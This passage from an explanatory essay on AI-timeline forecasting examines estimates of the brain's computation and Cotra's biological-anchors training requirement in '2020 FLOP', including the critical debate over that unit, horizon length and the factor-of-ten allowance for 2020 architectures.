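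Human neurons could be even more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reviews simulations in which a human neuron could produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. It also describes human dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which an artificial network needs more than one layer to do.

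A large network's success at predicting a neuron does not show that the neuron can do whatever the network can, just as, in Carlsmith's comparison, a supercomputer's success at forecasting a hurricane does not show that the hurricane can do whatever the supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's report, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Until someone runs such a test, 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s is best read as the computation needed to imitate neurons with one kind of network at one level of precision. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* uses a different design that also reproduces the effects of NMDA receptors.

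### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Another way to avoid modelling every neuron is to find a program that already does the work of some part of the brain, and multiply its cost by the size of the brain relative to that part. Moravec's estimate from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is the best-known older example. The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that for each fibre it detects edges or motion in a small patch of the image, ten times a second, because people cannot tell separate images apart much faster than that. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took a program about 100 calculations:

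10^6 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second

By his figures, the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and estimated that the brain performs 10^14 calculations per second, which equals the 100 million MIPS given in the previous section.

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to changes in light, and suppresses its signals while the eye jumps. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain, which should capture more of this processing. A network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, trained on salamander retinas, uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second. Most of this computation is in the first layer, which many cells could share. If 2,500 cells share that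 layer, the network uses about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a million cells. Carlsmith gets 10^14 FLOP/s from another network, by Batty and colleagues. He is unsure how either would scale up to a whole retina.

The table multiplies these figures by several measures of the brain's size relative to the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the networks' 10^13 to 10^14 |
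|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

Moravec defended scaling by mass and volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has also estimated the computation needed to simulate brains, preferred to scale by the number of neurons. The scaling method matters less than the choice of program, which changes the result by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 under any of the methods. Part of that gap may arise because Moravec required only useful vision, while the networks have to reproduce the retina's actual spikes. The retina may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, since it has fewer connections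 per cell, learns less, and passes signals almost entirely in one direction.

Carlsmith also tried the method on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, using programs that classify photographs. The formula is

brain FLOP/s = program's FLOP/s × increase needed to reach human level ÷ share of the brain that does the same work

EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier of the time, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the program would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. For his middle case, Carlsmith supposed that a classifier as reliable as a person would need 100 times as much, and that the task takes up 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

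Most of these inputs are guesses. The visual cortex is also involved in prediction, learning and the control of movement, so it isn't clear that any definite share of it classifies images. Carlsmith compares the question to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Such programs do have similarities to the brain. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* shows that networks trained only to recognise speech can predict the spikes of neurons in squirrel monkeys, but we can't infer from accurate predictions how much of the region's work the network does.

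The brain's figure here, like Moravec's rating of Deep Blue, depends on the efficiency of a program. If a classifier did equally well with a tenth of the computation, the figure would be a tenth as large. Among the programs available in 2020, BiT-L, a classifier that does better on unfamiliar photographs, used about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith's factor of 100 comes from this comparison. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in one image, used 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2.

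### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a possible ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain's 20 watts therefore allow at most

20 joules per second ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules per bit) = 7 × 10^21 bits per second

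An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, the ceiling is about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Current multiplier circuits erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the ceiling to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

These would be firm limits if the brain did ordinary arithmetic, but it may not. A computation can in principle avoid erasing anything, for example by keeping one of the two numbers it multiplies. The number of bits erased also doesn't measure how hard a problem is. Finding the prime factors of a large number loses no information, since multiplying them gives the number back, yet it can take an enormous number of operations. To turn the energy limit into a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith must assume that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or releases as much heat as erasing one would,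 and that a program can replace it with about one FLOP.

He finds this plausible because the brain uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase one bit. Cells get their energy from molecules of ATP, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of them per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Not every expert agreed, but these arguments are the main reason Carlsmith thinks requirements above 10^21 FLOP/s are unlikely.

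The imitation neuron gives a total of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The energy limit allows an ordinary 8-bit computer only about half that on the brain's 20 watts, so the brain cannot be doing that network's arithmetic the way an ordinary computer would. A computer might still need that many operations, because some physical processes take cells little energy but take many operations to simulate.

Carlsmith only briefly covers estimates based on communication. Without a measurement of how much computing the brain does, a reasonable first guess is that a brain and a computer that move information at similar rates also compute at similar rates. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 chip reads about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory and exchanges 3 × 10^11 with other chips. Since the chip is 10 to 300 times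 faster on these measures, the brain would compute no faster than one V100, or 10^14 FLOP/s.

Comparing memory gives a very different answer. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, the same as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' conversion from traversed edges, described in the previous section, is another version of this method, and its result falls in between. All these comparisons assume that the balance between communication and computation is similar in brains and chips, and Carlsmith gives them little weight.

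### Which program the figure describes

Carlsmith relies most on counting signals, and finds the arguments that his range is too high more convincing than the arguments that it is too low. He uses 10^15 FLOP/s in two separate claims. His headline claim is that some program, whatever its design, could probably match the brain with that much computation. In his appendix, he gives about 10^15 as the median for the FLOP/s required by a program that also works somewhat as the brain does. Restricting the design can only raise the minimum, so an unrestricted program might need much less. He does not estimate how much less, because that depends on how efficient algorithms can become.

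The meaning of "works as the brain does" is also unclear. Carlsmith illustrates this with the 6502, a simple processor that can run the video game Donkey Kong. A program could imitate the chip's transistors, its logic gates or only its overall layout. The game would play the same in each case, but the number of FLOP/s would differ. One simulation of the transistors ran at about a thousandth of the chip's speed, even though the computer running it had a clock about a thousand times faster.

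Neither claim concerns the programs that people are likely to write. Carlsmith says that if superintelligent aliens could match a brain using our current computers, we would still learn little about when humans will. To forecast when AI will arrive, he would rather know how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems that match the brain will use. Working programs, such as image classifiers, are better evidence about that number than synapse counts or energy limits. But the number depends on the methods developers have at the time, so two forecasters who agree completely about the brain could still disagree about it.

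## Computation counted under the algorithms of a given year

Cotra avoids this problem by holding the methods fixed. Her forecast estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model if developers could use only the architectures and learning algorithms of 2020. She expresses this requirement in "2020 FLOP".

A 2020 FLOP is the same addition or multiplication as any other FLOP. The year refers to the program, not the chip that runs it. To convert a later amount of computation into 2020 FLOP, a forecaster needs to know how much algorithms have improved since 2020, just as an economist converting a later sum of money into 2020 dollars needs to know how much prices have risen.

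### What counts as a 2020 method

Cotra explained her definition in a comment under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay attacking forecasts like hers. She starts with a task and a year, and imagines a team of good researchers starting work on the task that year. The team is about as large as the one that built AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and has perhaps two to five years. It can buy as much computation, data and low-skilled labour as it wants at that year's prices, even if the total cost exceeds all the money in the world.

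The difficulty of the task in that year is the smallest budget with which the team's best plan would work. The compute requirement is the amount of computation the team would buy with the part of that budget spent on computing.

A team limited to 2020 methods may buy any number of chips, make its model as large as it likes and train it for as long as it likes. It may also gather new data, adjust the training settings and combine known techniques. But it can't use an architecture or learning algorithm that researchers discover after 2020.

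Cotra admits the definition is convoluted and says it was the best she could do after about ten hours of thought. The team in the definition needs some time, because nobody can turn computers into a working system instantly. But a team given 20 years would invent many of the algorithms the definition is supposed to exclude.

Mixture-of-experts models illustrate the blurred boundary between 2020 methods and later algorithmic progress. Cotra's report, from July 2020, mentions one such model, GShard, so a much larger GShard clearly counts as a 2020 method. Yudkowsky suggested that researchers might refine the same technique until it reduced the computation required faster than Cotra assumed. A refinement belongs to 2020 if the team Cotra imagines would have found it within its few years, and counts as progress if it took the whole field a decade. Two careful forecasters could disagree about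 anything in between.

The definition is also based on the cheapest plan, which may not use the fewest FLOP. If chips are cheap and good data is expensive, the team might use ten times the computation to avoid collecting more data. The requirement therefore depends partly on 2020 prices, even though it is measured in FLOP.

A forecaster can revise this requirement and the estimate of affordable computation separately. For example, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses predictions from a forecasting tournament as inputs to Cotra's model to see how the model's output changes.

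### Whether 2020 methods could ever be enough

The definition assumes that some amount of computation would be enough. Several people questioned this in the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Their objection goes roughly as follows:

1. A requirement in 2020 FLOP is the smallest amount of computation with which 2020 algorithms could produce a transformative model.
2. Beyond some scale, an algorithm gains very little from more computation.
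3. The algorithms of 2020 may reach that scale before they produce a transformative model.
4. If so, no amount of computation is enough, or only an absurdly large amount.
5. The gain from better algorithms is the computation the old ones need divided by the computation the new ones need. If the old ones need an infinite amount, the gain is infinite too, and nobody can use it to convert a later budget into 2020 FLOP.

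Good historical evidence supports the second premise. Vanessa Kosoy, the critic in the exchange, asked whether Eliza-style chatbots, modeled on a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Yudkowsky's example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. Training one much larger model would have been simpler, but at the time there was no standard way to get better results by using a lot more computation.

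The third premise is harder to judge. Yudkowsky thought that if developers scaled up the GPT architecture to the size Cotra had calculated and trained it with the methods of the time, it would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed it would perform like a future GPT-4 but not much better. AI models have since far surpassed GPT-3, but their developers changed the training methods as well as the scale, so we still don't know how capable a model of that size would have been with the 2020 methods.

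In the same comments, Mark Xu defended the unit. Xu argued that transformative AI needs some number of 2020 FLOP, and that as algorithms improve, one FLOP in a later year achieves as much as N FLOP did in 2020. Xu thought N grows fairly predictably, because new algorithms replace old ones as the old ones stop benefiting from scale, which can keep the overall trend smooth.

Kosoy asked what a requirement in 2020 FLOP means if 2020 algorithms would need an astronomical number of operations. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough. He pointed to several hypothetical projects of that size that he had described elsewhere and asked what would stop them from being transformative. Kosoy replied, "I didn't ask how much, I asked what does it even mean."

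Kokotajlo then separated three questions. The first was what the unit meant, and he referred Kosoy to Cotra's report and to his own longer account. The second was whether 2020 algorithms could produce transformative AI with less than an astronomical amount of computation. He repeated his guess of 10^35, and said Cotra gave a 50 percent chance that this would be enough. The third was why anyone should trust an estimate based on a brain-sized neural network. He thought people shouldn't give that estimate very much weight, and that Cotra's framework didn't require them to.

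Kokotajlo was right to separate these questions. Cotra's definition has a clear meaning even if no amount of computation would be enough. A forecaster can also assign a probability to that possibility. If it is 20 percent for 2020 methods, the forecast probability of transformative AI cannot exceed 80 percent. Epoch AI notes that Cotra reserves 10 percent for the possibility that all her biological estimates are much too low.

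But this solution gives the wrong forecast if 2020 methods would never work and someone discovers a method in 2028 that does. The requirement in 2020 FLOP is infinite, and dividing it by any finite gain leaves it infinite. In the 20 percent of cases where the requirement is infinite, the model therefore predicts that transformative AI will never arrive, when it will really arrive soon after the discovery. A forecaster can infer almost nothing about the date from an infinite requirement.

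Scott Alexander considers another reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. A computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible continuation of the game. The search would take a finite amount of computation, though vastly more than exists in the world. On this view, every new idea in AI is a more efficient way of doing something that was already possible, and Cotra's model already includes improvements in efficiency. Alexander also shows how silly this reasoning can become, using an imaginary Victorian scientist who says that a spacecraft is just a more efficient ship, because people could always reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it.

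The finite number in this reply may be useless. Suppose exhaustive search needs 10^100 times as much computation as a good Go program. Closing that gap would take about 332 doublings of efficiency, or 830 years at one doubling every two and a half years. The field actually went from the first working deep networks to AlphaGo in about ten years. A requirement in 2020 FLOP helps forecast dates only if ordinary progress could make up for the inefficiency of 2020 methods.

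Kosoy also suggested that the number might come from extending the curve that relates computation to performance, whether or not any real algorithm could perform as the curve predicts. The forecaster would then have to say what level of performance is transformative. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict who will win, but nobody has a similar rating for performance in the real world. Kosoy saw no reason why one curve should hold across very different algorithms.

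Even a well-defined quantity can be a poor basis for a forecast. Yudkowsky points out that no one expects human-level AI as soon as computers can draw the brain's 20 watts. He thinks AI and brains will use computation as differently as they use energy. Xu partly agreed, accepting that a forecaster in 1950 could have estimated how many "1950 watts" a transformative system would need and been badly wrong, even if the forecaster tracked later improvements in efficiency well.

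Yudkowsky wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation, in which the character representing Open Philanthropy points out that his position is not entirely consistent. If 2020 methods might never work, Cotra's requirement could be far too low, so he can't also say that it is predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes this and separates his view that the method provides very little information about dates from his expectation that AI will arrive sooner than Cotra forecast.

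### Old methods with fifty times the computation

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to check the idea against history. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every h years, then methods that are t years old should be able to match a new result with

extra computation = 2^(t/h)

times as much. Cotra assumed that h was about two to three years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky worked out what this would mean for some well-known results:

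| Result to reproduce | Methods allowed | Extra computation implied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019 | Nothing invented after 2017, and no transformers | About 2 times |
| AlphaGo's professional-level play | Those of 2006 | 8 to 16 times |
| Any deep-learning result of 2021 | Those from before deep learning | About 50 times |

The last figure covers about 15 years. The formula gives 32 if the halving time is three years and 64 if it is two and a half years, so 50 is a reasonable summary.

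Yudkowsky chose 2006 because researchers were then just learning to train networks with several layers. In deeper networks, the signals used to adjust each layer tended to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. A researcher with 50 times the computation could have trained a wider network, which helped little, or a deeper one, which didn't work. Yudkowsky found it implausible that such a researcher could have reproduced everything deep learning had achieved by 2021.

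Kokotajlo guessed that Cotra would answer that the halving time is an average, since algorithms for some tasks have certainly improved much faster than for others. But the forecast is about one particular goal, and the average will be badly wrong for it if transformative AI resembles Go more than it resembles a typical task.

Cotra replied by restating her definition. She thought a good team could have matched GPT's performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo's several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the exact ratios. Her definition makes the test easier to pass than Yudkowsky's version because her team has years to work with its enormous computers. A team with AlphaGo's computing power in 2006 might have discovered how to train deep networks because it could try so many things.

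In the same discussion, Carl Shulman gave some support to this idea by observing that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software research adapts programs to the computers of the day. If so, the methods of 2006 look weak partly because nobody then had a reason to develop methods for the machines of 2016. But the more discoveries a forecaster allows the 2006 team to make, the less the result measures the algorithms of 2006.

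Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with a much later program, Stockfish 8. He estimated that modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation. But he found that the old software basically couldn't reach the standard of 2015, however much computation it had.

The same two decades of software progress therefore cut the computation needed by a factor of about 50 at the old level of play and by an almost unlimited factor at the new one. Researchers usually measure progress at the old level, by how much less computation new algorithms need to match an old result. A requirement in 2020 FLOP depends on the comparison at the new level, because it concerns old algorithms reaching a level that nobody has reached yet. A modest measured gain doesn't show that the old algorithms could have reached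 the new level with modestly more computation.

### Keeping the requirement and the supply in one unit

Even forecasters who accept 2020 FLOP as a unit can easily misuse it. Let R be the requirement in 2020 FLOP, C the physical FLOP that a developer can afford in some later year, and G the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and that year. The developer has enough computation when

C × G ≥ R, or equivalently C ≥ R ÷ G

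The first version measures both sides in 2020 FLOP, and the second measures both in physical FLOP as the later year's algorithms would use them. Any other combination compares different quantities, and the mistake is hard to see because every number is labeled "FLOP".

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, assumes the right software, which nobody has. One Rubin chip can perform 1.75 × 10^16 dense 8-bit operations per second at its peak, 17.5 times that estimate, but this does not show that the chip could run 17 human-level AIs with existing software.

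With Cotra's tenfold allowance for 2020 architectures, a model needs about 10^16 FLOP/s to work at human speed. A chip that achieved 40 percent of its peak would run such a model at 70 percent of human speed if the model fitted in its memory. Cotra's central guess is that the model would have 3 × 10^14 parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about a thousand of these chips.

The Alignment Newsletter says Cotra's key assumption is that if developers train a model that uses about as much computation as a brain, the result will probably be transformative. If that training took 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, one Rubin chip running at 40 percent of its peak would need about 4.5 million years, and a million chips would need about 4.5 years. The 10^30 FLOP is a total, so it can't be compared directly with the brain's FLOP/s, which is a rate.

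Yudkowsky accuses Moravec of a similar leap. Moravec estimated in a 1988 book that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and Yudkowsky presents him as predicting human-level AI when supercomputers reached that speed, around 2010. Commenters under the essay thought this was unfair. Moravec had expected $10 million supercomputers to reach the necessary speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030, and he put human equivalence about 40 years away.

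Yudkowsky defends Moravec for leaving out the computation used in training. In 1988, few AI systems had a long training phase. Programmers mostly wrote a program, such as one that played chess, and ran it. Even the assumption that training takes far more computation than running the model once reflects the algorithms of a particular period.

Another mistake is to count algorithmic progress twice. Suppose the requirement is 10^30 in 2020 FLOP, a developer can afford 10^27 physical FLOP, and algorithms have become 100 times as efficient since 2020.

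| Where the forecaster applies the gain | Requirement | Supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the supply only | 10^30 | 10^29 | Ten times too little |
| To the requirement only | 10^28 | 10^27 | Ten times too little |
| To both | 10^28 | 10^29 | Ten times more than enough |

The first two rows describe the same situation in different units. The third row shows no shortfall, although the developer has the same chips and algorithms. At the rates in the earlier simplified forecast, which total 1.3 doublings a year including algorithms, the real gap would take about two and a half years to close, but a forecaster who counts the gain twice would think it closed two and a half years ago.

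Forecasters can count algorithmic progress twice by accident. Epoch AI lists it among the things that make computation more affordable, while other accounts of the same forecast use it to reduce the requirement. A forecaster who takes the supply from Epoch AI and the requirement from one of the other accounts will count it twice. The same error occurs if a forecaster estimates the requirement from the performance of 2026 models and then multiplies the supply by all the algorithmic gains since 2020, because the 2026 models already include those gains.

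The opposite mistake is to keep an old requirement but change its base year. If algorithms became 100 times as efficient between 2020 and 2026, the conversion is

requirement in 2026 FLOP = 10^30 ÷ 100 = 10^28

If a forecaster starts again in 2026, uses 10^30 FLOP as the requirement "with current algorithms" and counts only later progress, the forecast leaves out six years of algorithmic improvement since 2020. With a supply of 10^27 physical FLOP, the gap would look like a factor of 1,000 and seem to take nearly eight years to close, when it is actually a factor of ten.

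Kokotajlo's figure of 10^35 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms, so it can't be compared directly with the physical FLOP used in a later training run. A large run in 2026 might take 10^26 physical FLOP, which is nine orders of magnitude less. If algorithmic efficiency had doubled every two and a half years since 2020, the adjusted gap would be about 8.3 orders of magnitude. If it had improved sixfold every year, the rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates for recent models, the gap would be about 4.3.

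## Converting brain FLOP/s into a training requirement

Cotra's requirement in 2020 FLOP starts from the brain. She takes the central 10^15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving, which assumes the right software, and converts it in steps:

10^15 brain FLOP/s × 10 = 10^16 FLOP per subjective second

10^16 FLOP per subjective second ÷ 10^1.5 = 3 × 10^14 parameters

3 × 10^14 parameters → training data → training FLOP

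Only the multiplication by ten converts the FLOP/s estimate for the brain into one for a 2020 program. The later steps describe how a neural network's size, data and computation are related.

A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a human does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. Running the model on faster chips shortens that time but doesn't change the FLOP it uses. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, uses about 10^12 FLOP per subjective second by the 2N rule, at three tokens per subjective second. This is a ten-thousandth of what Cotra expected a transformative model to use.

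To estimate the number of parameters, Cotra assumed that the model would use them much as the largest networks of 2020 did. Those networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. She thought 0.1 to 10 outputs a second would be enough to keep up with a person, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in 100 to 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. She chose about 30, a little above the middle of the range on a log scale, because she expected developers to limit the number of parameters to reduce the training data needed.

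The choice of 30 has a modest effect on training compute. Using GPT-3's ratio of about 6 instead would give the transformative model five times as many parameters and raise its training compute about fourfold.

### The training formula

Cotra's formula for the last step is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, 10^16.
- H is the effective horizon length, the experience in subjective seconds that the model needs to get one useful learning signal.
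- P is the number of parameters, 3 × 10^14.
- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. K × P^α is the number of learning signals that training requires.

Cotra based the constants on theory and on the data that existing models needed. In a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which for a transformative model gives

K × P^α = 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10^14 learning signals

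or about two per parameter. With a short horizon of 32 seconds and a long one of a year (3.2 × 10^7 seconds), the totals are

Short: 10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^32 FLOP

Long: 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^38 FLOP

| Horizon | Range of H | Middle value | Formula with central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
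| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

(Cotra's text puts the bottom of the long range at 8.8 hours, but that doesn't fit her median of a year.)

Using the central values in the formula gives results higher than Cotra's medians, by a factor of 20 for the short horizon and 2 for the long one. Cotra ran the formula on a probability distribution for each input, so anyone checking her figures by hand should expect a gap. Astral Codex Ten summarises the same three cases as 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, which are 10 to 100 times lower than her medians.

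For a model that learns from every token, the 6ND rule gives a rough check without H. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would train on 6 × 10^15 tokens and need 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP. That is very close to Cotra's short-horizon median, although she wrote two years before Hoffmann and colleagues published their scaling law.

The exponent α is fairly well supported. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that data should probably grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1. If a formula with α = 1 matched Cotra's at the size of GPT-3, it would require only about 4.4 times as much data as hers at 3 × 10^14 parameters. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes experiments in which compute requirements for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, also followed a power law in model size, with a similar exponent.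 But the multiplier, which includes H, varied a lot between environments.

### How long a horizon?

Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible. Her three median estimates of the training requirement differ by seven orders of magnitude, almost entirely because they assume different values of H.

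H is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has improved the model. A slot machine player learns the result in a second, while someone starting a company may wait ten years. One early reader of Cotra's report objected that her definition gives an amount of data, whereas the formula requires a length of time. Converting data to time requires estimating how long a person would take to process the data, which the reader considered a leap of faith.

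Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from the fact that people learn far more efficiently than current models. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while human professionals need a few years of practice. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and doubted that researchers could hand-write an algorithm that learns this efficiently. They would instead have to train a model to become an efficient learner, a method called meta-learning. To find out which of two similar models learns better, a developer might have to let each of them learn for months. In natural selection, comparing two animals also took a generation, which lasted months or years.

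She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. A person can approve or reject each step of a long task, so the model gets feedback long before the final outcome. A developer can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Skill at short tasks may make up for weakness at long ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 system had a horizon of only about two minutes, but it beat strong human players in games lasting about 20 minutes because its excellent fast combat compensated for mediocre strategy.

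Most training would mix short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a share q of the data trains skills that take one second, the same share of the remainder trains skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody had measured anything like q for a transformative task, and the average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if q is 0.2.

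H depends on the task and the training method, not on the brain's FLOP/s, so two forecasters who agree on the brain's FLOP/s and on the factor of ten can still arrive at training requirements that differ by a factor of millions.

### The factor of ten for 2020 architectures

The tenfold increase in F raises the final training requirement by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or 63, because a model that performs more FLOP also has more parameters, and more parameters need more data. Without the increase, the short-horizon case would need 3 × 10^30 FLOP. At the earlier simplified forecast's rate of 1.3 doublings a year, the difference amounts to about four and a half years.

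Cotra based the factor partly on Paul Christiano's rough comparison of human inventions with the organs or organisms that do the same job. Christiano estimated that artificial hearts and GPUs use 10 to 100 times as much energy as hearts and brains, and dialysis machines about 1,000 times as much as kidneys. Solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but take about 10,000 times as long to capture as much energy as was used to make them. Cotra summarised the pattern as human inventions being one to three orders of magnitude worse in use and three to five worse in manufacture.

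These comparisons are weak evidence about algorithms. We can't infer how many operations a neural network needs from a dialysis machine's electricity use. The comparison between GPUs and brains assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so we can't use it to estimate how many FLOP a program would need to do the same work as the brain. The gaps also change over time. By Christiano's estimate, processors became about 1,000 times more energy-efficient between 2000 and NVIDIA's V100, so the same comparison in 2000 would have put computers much further behind.

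Animals offered a more direct comparison. Cotra judged that computer-vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. She made a similar comparison between bees and AlphaStar. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander questioned what those two were supposed to be equally impressive at.

An intern at Open Philanthropy then examined the claim about bees using an experiment published by Zhang and colleagues in 2004. The researchers trained honeybees to fly through a maze where they saw one picture and then chose among four others. Sugar water was behind the matching picture. The bees trained only on identical pictures, but in the tests they had to choose a new picture of the same kind of thing, such as another landscape or plant stem. They chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

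The intern compared this with a neural network that Lee and colleagues had built to classify small images after seeing one example of each category. It was right 72.8 percent of the time with five categories to choose from, where the intern estimated that the bees would have managed about 55 percent. The computation for each choice was

Bee: 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s in the relevant third of the brain × 5 seconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP

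Network: 2 × 10^7 FLOP

By this estimate, the network did somewhat better with a thousandth of the computation. Taken literally, this suggests that a transformative model would need a thousandth of the brain's FLOP/s, whereas Cotra assumed it would need ten times the brain's FLOP/s.

The intern acknowledged that the comparison favours the network. Lee and colleagues built it for this one task, whereas a bee also has to fly, navigate and find food. The bees saw the pictures at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels, and bees sometimes fail even when shown an exact match. The five seconds is a guess, and the estimate of the bee's FLOP/s relies on Carlsmith's assumptions about human neurons. A reviewer who allowed for the network's narrowness guessed that the thousandfold advantage should shrink by a factor of 50, which would give a transformative model a twentieth of the brain's computation.

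The table shows the effect of each answer on the short-horizon case, with everything else unchanged.

| Model's FLOP relative to the brain | FLOP per subjective second | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (Cotra) | 10^16 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Equal | 10^15 | 3 × 10^30 |
| One twentieth (the reviewer's guess) | 5 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| One thousandth (the bee result taken literally) | 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

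The last figure is too low to be credible if the horizon is short. A large training run in 2026 uses about eight times as much computation, with better algorithms than those of 2020, and such runs have not yet changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The reviewer's figure is harder to dismiss.

Cotra allowed for about three orders of magnitude of error on either side of her estimate, so the factor could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10,000. F therefore spans six orders of magnitude, which under the formula becomes almost eleven for training compute.

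An estimate that scales up from a working program does not need the factor. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* starts with a network that uses 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image, assumes ten images a second, and scales up from 280 million neurons in the visual cortex to 86 billion in the whole brain. The result, 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, happens to be close to Cotra's 10^16. But it already reflects how efficiently an artificial network recognises images, so multiplying it by ten would count the inefficiency twice. The estimate is probably too low, because the visual cortex also follows motion and combines the blurred fragments that the eye collects as it moves, and because the retina has 120 million light-sensitive rods, while the network's input has a quarter of a million pixels.

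The conversion can also be tested on an animal that AI may already have matched. A bee has about 10^9 synapses. If each accounts for one FLOP/s, as Cotra assumed for mice, the factor of ten gives a model with 10^10 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^8 parameters. With a medium horizon, training it would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times what GPT-3 used. A critic of the method argued that AI had reached this level earlier than such a calculation implies. But a short horizon lowers the figure to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, well within the budgets of 2020. It isn't clear why a bee would need the medium horizon, so the test is more informative about the choice of horizon than about the factor of ten.

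### What a FLOP is worth in a lifetime, a genome or evolution

Cotra gave the three neural-network cases 65 percent of her probability. She divided another 25 percent among three other biological comparisons, which she called anchors. For each of these, a forecaster must decide how many 2020 FLOP would replace one FLOP in the biological total.

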